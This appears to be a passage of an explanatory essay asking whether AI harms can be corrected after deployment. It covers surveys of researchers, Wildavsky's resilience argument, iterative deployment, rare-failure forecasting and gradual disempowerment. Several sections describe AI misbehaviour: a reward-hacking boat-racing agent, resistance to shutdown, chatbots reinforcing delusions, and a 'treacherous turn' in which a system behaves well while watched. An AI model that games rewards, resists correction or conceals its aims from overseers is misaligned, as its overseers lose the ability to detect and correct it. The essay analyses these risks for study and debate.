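# Can AI risks be corrected after they appear?

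## What does it mean to correct AI risks after they appear?

The see-and-respond strategy relies on people to notice and correct harm from an artificial intelligence (AI) system after it occurs, instead of preventing it beforehand. Its supporters reason that people would notice if an AI system in use were harmful. Users would complain, engineers would find the cause, and the company would repair the system, withdraw it or turn it off. Software firms already work this way when they release a program, collect reports of faults and send out a corrected version. Iterative deployment is a related but more deliberate approach, in which a company releases increasingly capable systems in steps so that it can learn from each release how to make the next one safer.

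If people can correct nearly every AI harm after it occurs, burdensome precautions before release add little benefit. People must either prevent or accept any harm they cannot correct.

Deployment means putting an AI system to real use, whether within the company that built it or by the public. A company may run a new model on its own code and computers for some time before any customer uses it, and harm can begin during this internal use.

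Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, gave a simple example in a June 2022 talk, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI*. Designers wanted a program to win a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for scoring points. The program scored well without racing by circling in a corner of the course and collecting bonus items as they reappeared. Anyone watching the screen could see the fault, and it hurt nobody. People who trust that AI risks can be corrected after they appear expect more serious misalignment to be about as easy to spot.

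Other AI harms include accidents, misuse and gradual social harm. In an accident, a system does damage that nobody wanted, whether from misalignment, bad data or a task beyond its abilities. In misuse, a person uses the system to cause harm, and the system may work exactly as designed. Gradual social harm builds up from many uses, none of which looks like a failure. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use finer categories, adding organisational failure and competitive pressure to misalignment and misuse. They also argue that people could gradually lose their say over important decisions as their dependence on AI grows, without any single decisive incident.

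Correction depends on the type of harm. After an accident, engineers can look for a fault in the system. After misuse, there may be nothing in the system to fix, and the remedy is to block the user, restrict the feature or call the police. When harm builds gradually, there is no obvious time to respond.

### Do researchers believe it?

Between 2 February and 4 March 2022, Gates interviewed 86 researchers who had papers accepted in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences. Gates wrote to them without mentioning risks from advanced AI and talked with each for 40 to 60 minutes over Zoom. Gates mainly asked when AI might become general enough to do a chief executive's job, and what they thought of two arguments: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off.

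Researchers gave versions of the see-and-respond answer to all three questions. Asked about general AI, some said that if the field were on its way to building it, people would see the danger, stop, and shut the system down. Asked about unintended behaviour, some expected that developers would test things first and that it would turn out fine. In response to the argument about shutdown, some said that people could physically stop the machine, and others that human overseers or a second AI would monitor it.

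These replies differ more than they first appear to. Testing before release is a form of prevention, and it resembles see-and-respond only in that somebody has to see the failure in the laboratory. Physically stopping a machine requires somebody to know already that it is doing harm. Shutting the system down assumes the most, because people must notice the danger, agree about it and act together. Gates was often sceptical of this, and wondered how good humans are at stopping something with huge amounts of money, power and people behind it. His doubt is about people rather than the machine, since an owner might choose not to use an off switch that works.

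Gates had more sympathy for another reply, that it is hard to predict how future AI systems will fail until they are closer to being built. People who worried about AI in the 1950s knew nothing of deep learning, the method behind today's systems, and could hardly have made much progress on its risks. Gates accepted this as a reason to wait if advanced AI is several scientific revolutions away, but thought it a much weaker reason if it might arrive in ten, twenty or forty years.

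Gates gave no counts for these replies in the talk, so we know from the interviews that some working researchers hold the view, but not how many. Most of the interviewees were senior graduate students in the United States or Europe, only about 39% had heard of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), and some interviews didn't reach the argument about shutdown. In reply to a reader's question, Gates wrote that the response rate was generally very low and had biased the sample. All the interviews took place before ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

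Severin Field (2025) built a questionnaire from Gates's interviews for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey published in January 2025. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field used the language model Claude to extract the objections from 42 of the interview transcripts, then reworded the top nine as statements for people to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One of the statements was "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly."

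Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Of these, 35% agreed with the statement. The average rating was 2.76, a little below the neutral midpoint of 3, and ratings varied more on this statement than on any of the other eight. The average was 2.93 among academics, 2.71 among people in industry and 1.29 among AI safety researchers.

The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is striking, but it rests on very few people. Field reports that safety researchers made up 9.3% of the 111 respondents, which would be about ten people. The published averages suggest there were even fewer, because all nine of the group's averages are consistent with seven respondents. If there were seven, at least five chose "strongly disagree" and none agreed. Most came from the Cambridge fellowship programme through which Field carried out the survey.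 Their answers fit what one would expect of people who study the question for a living, but the group is far too small to measure what safety researchers in general think.

Agreement also varied with what people knew. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought that people can always just turn off their AIs, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that much of the scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the literature. That is possible, but the figures fit equally well with people who were already worried being more likely to read about safety. Field also had respondents read a short text, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and rate the statements again. Their answers barely changed. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that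 ignorance is the main cause.

The 35% doesn't measure support for see-and-respond as a whole, for two reasons. First, the statement includes the word "always", so a researcher who believed that people could turn off a misbehaving system in nearly every case might still not agree with it. Second, respondents could agree with it and still worry about catastrophic risks. In the same sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about those risks, so at least one respondent in ten must have agreed with both statements. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one respondent named the idea that AIs can be turned off if they behave badly.

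### What the strategy needs

Turning a system off is only one part of correcting it. Five conditions must hold for people to correct a harm after it appears.

1. Somebody notices the harm and traces it to the AI system. Noticing alone is not enough, since people who blame the wrong cause will repair the wrong thing.
2. The response time is shorter than the time the harm takes to become serious. Response time is the time needed to notice the harm, plus the time to decide what to do, plus the time to carry out the correction. The clock starts when the harm begins, so a slow discovery uses up time that nobody knew was passing.
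3. People can stop the system. This is harder if many copies are running in many places, or if other services depend on it. It would be harder again if the system worked against being stopped, the so-called off-switch problem, although Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the case for expecting a catastrophe from this needs substantial further assumptions and evidence.
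4. People can undo the damage. Irreversible harm is damage that no later action can undo, whatever anyone has learned from it.
5. Those with the authority to act do so. They may be an engineer on duty, a company's board or a government, and they may have reasons to delay. Climate change is the familiar case of a danger that people recognised long before they did much about it.

Sienicki and Sienicki find that the idea of an off switch relies on much the same assumptions: that people identify the danger in time, that the danger is in one place, that people can interrupt the system safely, and that somebody is in a position to authorise the interruption.

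An ordinary software fault shows how correction works when all the conditions hold. Suppose an online shop updates its payment program on Monday night, and the new version charges some customers twice. On Tuesday morning, customers find duplicate payments on their bank statements and complain. The shop's engineers see that the double charges began within minutes of the update, so they know where to look. By noon they decide to restore the old version, which takes ten minutes. The whole response takes less than a day, while serious consequences, such as a customer missing the rent or the shop losing its contract with the card companies, would have taken days or weeks.

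Stopping the program is easy because it runs on the shop's own machines, the old version is still in storage, and the program does nothing to keep itself running. The shop has a record of every payment, so it can refund each customer exactly. The engineer on duty may restore the old version without asking anyone, and the shop has a strong reason to want this done quickly, since each hour of delay means more refunds and more angry customers.

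The shop's correction worked, but a single different detail could have spoiled it, even if the fault were still an ordinary software fault. If the program had overcharged everyone by two pence, it might have run for a year before anyone looked. If it had been buying and selling shares, it could have ruined the firm before the first complaint arrived. If it had exposed customers' card numbers to thieves, the shop could have paid for new cards but could not have made the old numbers secret again. And if the two-pence overcharges had added up to a large profit, a manager who found out might have delayed fixing the program.

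The program might also have been running on machines that the shop did not control, as is normal for an AI model with open weights. A model's weights are the numerical parameters, learned in training, that determine what it does. When a developer publishes them, anyone can copy the model and run it. The developer can release a corrected version and ask people to use it, but cannot delete the old one from their computers. This may be tolerable when the flaw causes accidents, because most users would rather have a model that works. But someone who is misusing the model does not want the repair, and may keep the old version because of the flaw.

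The conditions also affect one another. Good monitoring shortens the response time, and being able to pause a system gives people more time to decide what to do. If they can completely undo the damage, a slow response mainly causes expense and frustration. Otherwise, they have to stop the system before the damage occurs, and what they learn from the first failure may come too late to help.

For this reason, a good record of fixing small faults is limited evidence about large ones. As Gates described it, people are usually confident because they have solved everything so far, and when a system doesn't work, they fix it and send it out again. Trial and error can continue through any number of failures, as long as people can try again after each one. A company might correct a thousand faults this way and still have no evidence that it could correct one that prevented another attempt.

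Anyone who argues that an AI failure would be beyond correction has to explain why both intervention and recovery would fail. Sienicki and Sienicki take the possibility of human extinction seriously, but they insist that predicting severe disruption is a much weaker claim than predicting permanent loss. Human populations are scattered and live in different circumstances, some could adapt even after a very bad disaster, and recovery doesn't require rebuilding the same institutions.

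## What is the case for fixing problems as they arise?

Defenders of the see-and-respond strategy make a serious case that prevention can do harm too, and that people rarely know enough about a new danger to prevent it in the right way. Berkeley political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made this argument at length in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. He wrote about chemicals, nuclear power and accident law rather than AI, but people who favor fixing AI problems as they arise use much of the same reasoning.

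### Safety through trial and error

Wildavsky compared two ways of dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting a danger and preventing it before it does damage. Resilience means coping with unforeseen dangers after they appear and learning from them. The chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience* gives a medical example of each. A government that forbids the sale of certain drugs practises anticipation. A drug industry that can invent treatments for new diseases gives society resilience.

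He thought that governments had come to demand "trial without error", meaning that nobody may try a new thing until they can show that it will do no harm. But people often find out whether something is harmful by trying it, so a ban on trials stops them from collecting the evidence they need to lift the ban. The ban also prolongs existing dangers. Suppose a regulator holds back a new heart drug for five years because it might damage the liver. Some heart patients whom the drug would have saved die during those years, but nobody can identify them, whereas everyone would know who the victims were if the regulator had approved the drug and it had damaged livers.

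Preventing one risk can also push people towards another. Walter Olson gave several examples in *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a sympathetic review of the book in Reason. If a government bans cyclamates (sweeteners), people eat more saccharin. If it blocks nuclear power, they burn more coal and wood. If needless precautions make flying expensive, more people drive between cities. People may also understand the substitute less well. According to the website Contemporary Thinkers, Wildavsky warned that banning slightly toxic drugs with long records of use could lead to replacements about which much less was known.

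In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, the sociologist James Short (1990) traced Wildavsky's case to three principles. One is that certainty is never available. Another is that the same acts and objects produce both safety and harm, so nobody can remove the harm without changing anything else. The third, which Wildavsky called "the rule of sacrifice," is that a whole system stays safe because its parts take risks and some of them fail. For instance, when some restaurants go bankrupt, the surviving ones learn what not to do, and the town still has places to eat.

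Wildavsky noted that under the rule of sacrifice, backups protect a system only if they fail independently of the parts they back up. A thousand restaurants with different cooks meet this condition fairly well, but a thousand companies using the same AI model do not, because any flaw in the model is present in all of them at once.

Wildavsky held that prevention is a better strategy than resilience only when people know what the danger is, when it will come, how to prevent it and how much prevention is enough, and then act on that knowledge. For example, a town that floods every spring should build a wall. Short described the rule in terms of how predictable the change is and how much people know about what to do. Wildavsky preferred anticipation when both were high, but he wanted more resilience and less anticipation when only one was, because preventive measures based on half the necessary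 knowledge could do more harm than good.

In April 1979, days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania, Wildavsky (1979) denied that it had refuted his thesis that taking no risk is the highest risk of all. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, he replied that accidents show that risk is part of life.

Short found much of this convincing but thought one of Wildavsky's inferences went too far. Wildavsky had argued that since society keeps getting safer despite new hazards, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short answered that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only recently discovered, and that people became safer partly because governments monitored public health more actively than Wildavsky's policies seem to allow. He also objected that adding up benefits and harms across a whole society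 ignores who suffers the harm, and that a better average is little comfort to people whose lives may be damaged by someone else's experiment.

Martin Katzman (1988), reviewing *Searching for Safety* for the *Cato Journal*, offered a simpler rule. Anticipation is worthwhile for a familiar technology whose accidents are not catastrophic. For an unfamiliar technology, anticipation is difficult or impossible, and a general ability to respond to emergencies may be a better use of resources. The rule does not separately address a technology that is both unfamiliar and potentially catastrophic, which is how people worried about advanced AI describe it. In that case, Wildavsky's argument gives good reason to think that prevention will be clumsy, but much less reason to think that recovery will be possible.

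### Learning from systems in use

In 2025, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defended a version of trial and error in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company had once expected a sudden jump from systems that solved toy problems to world-changing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means roughly an AI system that can do any mental task at least as well as a person. It now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems.

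How closely each AI system resembles the next determines how much developers can learn from today's systems. If the dangerous system will be quite unlike anything before it, a company learns little from watching the current one in use and can only rehearse by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. If each system closely resembles the next, its faults are the best available guide to those of its successor. OpenAI concluded that deployment helps safety if AI progress is continuous in this way.

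OpenAI gave a second reason, which is close to Wildavsky's. It does not assume that theory alone can predict every problem in aligning AI, and it thinks laboratory experiments need to be followed by tests in the real world. A company might hire a hundred people to look for faults in a chatbot for a month. After release, millions of people use it for homework, medical worries, tax returns and fraud, and some of them will find faults that nobody on the team would have looked for. Gradual release also gives people time to get used to each new ability. Schools, for example, can change how they set essays before the next system arrives.

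OpenAI wrote that the best time to act is before a risk fully materialises, and that it tests models both before and after release. It also wants several layers of defence, so that an accident would require all of them to fail. But it said that lessons from earlier models or other training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future ones, which weakens its case somewhat. The company still believes that systems change gradually enough for people to learn from each, and its experience with long-running models in 2026 tested that belief in practice.

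Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, accepted most of this but objected to OpenAI's account of how it released GPT-2, a language model, in 2019. In 2025 OpenAI cited that release as an example of the excessive caution that goes with expecting a sudden jump. It had at first withheld the full model because it feared malicious use, though it let a few news outlets try a demonstration. It later released a partial version, then the full one some months after that. Many academics at the time called the fears overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

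Brundage, who had taken part in the decision, replied in March 2025 that none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden jump, according to Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. The company had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which made the launch an early case of iterative deployment. Many security experts had thanked OpenAI for it. On this account, OpenAI was citing a success of its present method as a mistake it had moved on from.

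GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but this does not settle the dispute. Nobody knew this beforehand, and the precaution only delayed the release by some months, so it could have been reasonable even though no serious harm appeared.

Brundage cared about the history because he thought OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof for later decisions, under which concerns are treated as alarmist and nobody acts on them without "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers." He summed up the attitude as "Otherwise, just keep shipping" and called it very dangerous for advanced AI.

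Suppose a tester finds that a new model gives useful advice on breaking into hospital computers in one out of five hundred attempts. Before release, the tester can't point to a hospital that has been harmed, because no outsider has used the model. If the company requires proof of serious harm to delay a release, the tester can never delay one. Wildavsky would reply that the opposite rule is just as bad, since a company that must prove its model harmless can never release anything. A release in steps, as with GPT-2, avoids both problems by letting the company try the model on a scale small enough to stop.

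Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases systems very often and changes little between releases. He was not convinced that OpenAI's releases would meet this condition, because some new systems could differ significantly from earlier ones. He also found it odd to announce relying less on theory, when it makes sense to use every available tool. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, objected that gradual release may expose the public to harmful abilities before the company has dealt with them. His objection applies even if the company learns everything it hoped to, because it may learn only after people have been harmed.

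### Why not wait?

In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) went further than OpenAI and asked why anyone should put much effort into controlling advanced AI before knowing what it looks like. He assumed that AI would develop like energy or transport, with many suppliers competing, their systems improving gradually, and people dealing with most problems as they appeared.

In that world, Hanson argued, AI systems would mostly help and hurt people by taking over roles that humans hold now, such as employer, supplier or soldier. Competition already limits the harm people do in these roles. A worker can leave a bad employer, and other armies can oppose a hostile one. An AI in such a role might be cleverer than the people around it, but it would face competing AIs, and those people would have their own AI advisers.

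Hanson then turned to loss of control. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to where passengers were waiting, the firm would quickly notice and replace it. An AI that ran the whole firm and ignored its investors would be harder to deal with, and one that ran an army and ignored the government would be harder still. Hanson conceded that such an AI might do substantial damage before its owners could cut off its supplies. But he argued that managers and generals already seize control from time to time, that societies have methods for dealing with this, and that insurance can compensate bystanders for many other losses.

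The taxi example works because the failure spoils the service the firm sells. In a discussion of *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, one programmer objected that companies are good at catching faults where they can easily measure lost revenue, as in payments and registration, but much worse elsewhere. The programmer also doubted that a highly capable misaligned AI would reduce a company's revenue before it took over. Insurance can pay for a crashed car, but after a large enough disaster there may be no solvent insurer and no sum of money that could fully compensate the victims.

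Hanson's argument for waiting is harder to dismiss. Engineers have usually learned to control a system by knowing in detail how it works, and nobody has that knowledge of a system that doesn't exist yet. People can also invest money now and have more to spend on research later. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that for most things people should wait until problems "show themselves in a substantial form", though there could be exceptions. He still thought it worth having perhaps a hundred people work on AI risk. He also worried that too many enthusiasts would predict doom too early, and that the public would stop listening when it did not come.

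But at the time, Hanson expected advanced AI to take something like centuries. As Gates observed, the case for waiting is much weaker if advanced AI might arrive within a few decades.

Hanson thought his opponents' argument depended on AI progress being "lumpy", with a few breakthroughs carrying one team far beyond everyone else. He found this implausible because small jumps in particular fields usually average out into smooth progress across a broad one. He was puzzled that many researchers who also rejected sudden jumps still treated AI risk as urgent. A commenter on *Linkpost: Robin Hanson, Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, another LessWrong discussion, replied that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, expects fairly smooth progress and still worries about AI takeovers. The commenter wanted Hanson to say which step in such people's reasoning was wrong.

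Smooth progress can also produce sudden effects. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested in his *Alignment Newsletter* that humans can do so many tasks because of a few underlying abilities, such as learning from other people. If a hundred jobs all required roughly the same level of reading comprehension, a system just below that level could do none of them, and a slightly better one could do nearly all. Employers would see many jobs change at once, even though engineers had seen only a small improvement in the underlying ability.

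Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, defends gradual correction by comparing AI with the jet engine. Engineers built jet engines without a complete theory of how they would fail, found out why they failed and improved them over decades, until people could cross an ocean on two engines without worrying. LeCun expects AI to become safe in much the same way, through many careful improvements to working designs.

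This is good evidence that a dangerous machine can become very safe without anyone foreseeing every fault. But aviation combined trial and error with a good deal of prevention. Engineers ran jet engines on test stands until they broke, and regulators required proof of safety before an airline could use a new design. Even the worst engine failure also left other aircraft flying and engineers alive to study the wreckage. The comparison holds only if an AI failure would also leave people able to study what went wrong.

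Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the fullest recent defence of resilience in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt a new tool even after it works. They want governments to prepare for surprises by strengthening society's defences, rather than rely entirely on one prediction or on keeping powerful AI in a few hands. Better email filters, for instance, help against AI-written scam emails no matter which model a criminal uses. People have to build such defences before the harm occurs, so Narayanan and Kapoor's version of resilience takes more work than Hanson's waiting.

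Several former AI insiders and forecasters dispute the assumptions behind fixing problems as they arise. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict "speed limits" hold back its progress, and that people can control AI systems well enough without aligning them. The dispute over speed matters for resilience because a bank that improves its defences every year can keep up with criminals who improve at the same rate, but not with criminals who improve every week.

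### Do quick fixes cure only symptoms?

In 2019 the research group AI Impacts interviewed four researchers who thought AI safety would probably work out "by default": Christiano, Shah, Hanson and Adam Gleave. Shah summarised the interviews in his newsletter, reporting that all four doubted the traditional arguments for AI risk and thought sudden jumps fairly unlikely. They also expected that researchers would understand the problem better as systems grew more powerful, and that the wider machine-learning community would then try to fix it.

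Shah was optimistic because he expected people to see problems in advance and solve them, since nobody wants to build misaligned AI. He thought critics were most likely to disagree with him about whether researchers would solve the underlying problems, as he expected, or settle for "a bandaid fix that doesn't scale", meaning a patch that works on today's systems and fails on stronger ones.

A commenter on the newsletter supported the critics with an example from image generation. Until about 2014, researchers judged image-generating programs mainly by a statistical measure of how well they accounted for the whole range of real pictures. Then a new kind of program, the generative adversarial network, produced much more convincing pictures, and researchers began to focus on how good the pictures looked. It took them a while to realise that these programs left out entire kinds of image. For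 example, a program trained on photographs of animals might draw superb dogs but never a horse. The commenter thought most attempts to fix this left the basic fault in place.

Shah agreed that machine-learning researchers often work this way, but said they do so only where the results don't immediately matter. For example, many people who use image generators just want a few good pictures. He asked for a case in which a patch had caused real harm.

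The commenter cited the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car hit a woman walking her bicycle across the road. Uber's software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, which could make the car brake or swerve violently. Uber told crash investigators that it had dealt with this through "action suppression". When the software detected an emergency, it held back the planned braking for one second while the system checked the hazard and calculated another path, or the human operator could take over.

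If even the hardest permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the car's software sounded a warning and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking as hard as it could to make the impact less severe.

The commenter argued that the basic problem was that the software couldn't tell safe situations from dangerous ones, and that the delay didn't fix this. The delay made false alarms less troublesome by making the car slower to respond to real ones. Uber had a reason for the delay, since braking hard unnecessarily can also cause a crash, and a person was in the driver's seat as a backup. But a car going 40 miles an hour travels almost 60 feet during a one-second delay.

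The Uber case is a problem for see-and-respond because Uber had followed that strategy. Its engineers noticed a fault in use and corrected it. Because false alarms were frequent and real emergencies were rare, the engineers had plenty of evidence that the correction helped but much less about its drawbacks. Correcting a system mainly in response to its most common failures may make a rare, serious failure more likely, even though the system will seem for some time to be improving in ordinary use.

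Shah also argued that people are more likely to fix a problem properly when the harm would be greater and the evidence is stronger. Developers release biased AI systems, for example, because they think the benefits outweigh the harm, not because they think they have solved the problem of bias. If researchers had compelling evidence that a certain kind of AI would kill everyone, they would surely not settle for a superficial fix.

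That is plausible for a danger everyone can see. The commenter was more worried about problems that nobody has recognised or that people wrongly believe they have fixed. A researcher might notice something odd in a small model and publish the work anyway, and someone else might later run the same design with a thousand times the computing power. Uber's engineers knew that cars kill people, but they didn't have a good way of telling when their own car was about to kill someone.

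### Where defenders and critics agree

Nobody in this debate objects to correcting ordinary faults after release. Errors like the online shop's double charges are small enough to tolerate, frequent enough to learn from, and correctable.

The defenders also accept that not every danger can be fixed as it arises. Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, and Hanson allowed for exceptions to his advice to wait. OpenAI wrote that the risks of some future models may come to outweigh their benefits. It might then test a model only in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument against trial and error concerns the extreme case, a disaster that leaves nobody able to try again.

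People still disagree about whether advanced AI will keep producing manageable errors, and even the optimists' answers depend heavily on how suddenly it arrives. In his 2019 interview, Shah put the chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe at around 90%, even without extra work by people focused on the long-term future. Asked to assume a sudden jump in AI, he put the chance of doom at 70%, though he said he was far less sure of that figure than of his others.

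## Would harmful AI be noticed in use?

The online shop's customers noticed the double charges within hours. Harm from an AI system may be harder to notice. A failure may be so rare that testers never see it, the damage may fall on many people a little at a time, or the system may behave well whenever people are watching.

### Failures too rare for tests

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every 10 million uses, and its developer tests it 10,000 times before release. If p is the failure rate and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 10,000 tests, that chance is about 0.1%, so the developer will almost certainly see no dangerous answers. Over a billion uses, the chatbot will give about 100.

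Passing 10,000 tests doesn't rule out failure rates much higher than one in 10 million. A chatbot that failed an average of once in every 3,300 uses would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10-million failure, the developer would need about 30 million tests.

Deployment is much better than testing at producing rare failures, as OpenAI argued in defence of releasing models in steps. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in ten million uses, and people use it a billion times a day, the first dangerous answer will come after about a quarter of an hour on average. But somebody still has to recognise that the answer is dangerous. A hundred people might each get one bad answer about combining medicines, and their doctors might blame the resulting illnesses on something else. When people misuse the chatbot, the dangerous answer is what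 they wanted, so they have no reason to complain.

If an AI's first failure in use only misinforms somebody, the developer can learn from it before more failures occur. But the first failure may also be a serious one. For example, the AI may give a terrorist the missing step in making a biological weapon, and the developer may not learn of the flaw until after an attack.

One response is to predict rare failures from small tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the AI company Anthropic, tried this by estimating each question's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model would give a harmful answer to it on any one try. In an ordinary test, the model gets each question once, and the result is recorded as harmful or not. A question that draws a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, but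 would usually look safe in such a test.

The riskiest question in a set of 1,000 will usually be riskier than the riskiest in a set of 100, because there are more questions. The researchers used this pattern to estimate how risky the worst question would be in a much larger set. They converted each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict record floods, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score should fall in nearly a straight line as the score increases, at the high end of many distributions. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the small test and extended it.

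They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 questions to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time. A tenfold error is large for most purposes, but a developer can still use such a forecast to judge whether to expect a failure in the first week or not for years. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they give developers false confidence.

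Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk could be high even when no single request was likely to produce harm. For example, if an attacker sends 10,000 requests and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 63%.

The method has been checked only for use up to 1,000 times larger than the test, whereas popular models answer billions of requests a day. It also assumes that people will ask the same kinds of questions after release. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a follow-up from 2026, still makes this assumption.

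The follow-up used 309 questions with 25 rewordings of each, and its estimates from 30% of them gave reliable forecasts for the other 70%. Both groups came from the same pool, so developers can learn little from the result about questions of a new kind.

New kinds of use matter because a model may answer a test question well and still act badly in a long conversation. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an example in the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). He said that chatbots all choose sleep when asked whether to tell a person with symptoms of psychosis to get some sleep or that they are the chosen one. But he cited news reports that chatbots have sometimes reinforced users' delusions in practice.

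Developers must also decide which behaviour to forecast, so they can't forecast a danger nobody has thought of. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published safety policies of 12 AI companies with 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Their policies concentrated on dangers already listed, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The study scored written promises, so some companies may do more than their policies require.

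### Harm without a single event

Some harms might go unnoticed even if every part of them were visible. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government through a long series of small improvements in AI, even if no system seized power.

The argument is that institutions serve people's interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People also control institutions by voting and choosing what to buy. As AI takes over more of the work, institutions need people less and so have less reason to serve them. If people lose influence in one area, they can also lose it in others. For example, companies that need fewer workers might use their profits to lobby for laws that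 make it easier to replace more workers.

In a hypothetical city housing office, AI first sorts applications. A year later, it also drafts the decisions, and officials check them. The drafts are usually good, so officials begin to sign them unread. After ten years, nobody in the office can judge a difficult application without the AI. An applicant can complain about an unfair refusal, and the office can correct it, but nobody files a complaint as the officials gradually lose the ability to decide for themselves.

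*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent or defining event. In its example, AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford basic needs. Much of the response would then have to come from outside the AI companies, through managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

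Critics think people can correct a danger that develops slowly. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, contrasts gradual disempowerment with an AI takeover or coup, where it may be too late to respond once the danger is apparent. A slow loss of power would give people time to study the problem as it developed, and powerful AI could help them. If everyone were losing power, everyone would also have a strong reason to stop it.

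The notes also dispute that everyone would lose. People who lost their wages could still own companies and land, or tax the income that AI produced. Power might end up with a small group of owners and officials, which would be a serious but different harm. Those owners and officials could ask truthful AI advisers whether they too were about to lose control.

Defenders of the theory reply that formal power often isn't real power. The British government collects taxes in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how it spends them. Critics answer that earlier kings lost much of their power in a civil war and a revolution, which nobody could have overlooked.

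I think the critics are right that people would probably notice large losses, but their argument relies on people listening to what they are told.

 

The notes also outline a more convincing version of the scenario, in which most people come to prefer AI that plays down the risks and ignore rigorous studies showing that this AI's judgement is poor.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that theories of gradual disempowerment describe how one loss of influence leads to another, but not how people might resist. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds it implausible that societies would fail to reflect on such a large change. People also act on what they expect. If customers believe that a sound bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. In the same way, fear of advanced AI could cause serious conflict before the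 AI arrives.

This is a good reason to doubt that people would passively become powerless. But they can resist a change without understanding its cause. Workers who lose their jobs to AI might blame immigrants or foreign competition, and a government that acted on their complaints would address the wrong cause.

People might also see the change clearly but disagree about whether it is harmful. In a reply to Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. He pointed out that the aristocracy lost influence through the industrial revolution, which people don't generally regard as bad.

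### Systems that behave well while watched

A system could also hide the harm it would do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this possibility the treacherous turn in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose an AI system has aims its makers did not intend and can work out that they would retrain it or shut it down if they knew. While the system is weak, resistance would fail, so cooperating serves its aims best. Once it is strong enough to resist successfully, it no longer has that reason to cooperate.

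A concealing system would behave the same way as a cooperative one while it was weak. Suppose a company puts the chance of concealment at 10%. If a concealing system would pass every test, the company should still put the chance at 10% after 500 passes. But if a concealing system would give itself away in 1% of tests, the estimate should fall below 0.1% after 500 passes in a row. Good behaviour is therefore more reassuring the more often a concealing system would slip.

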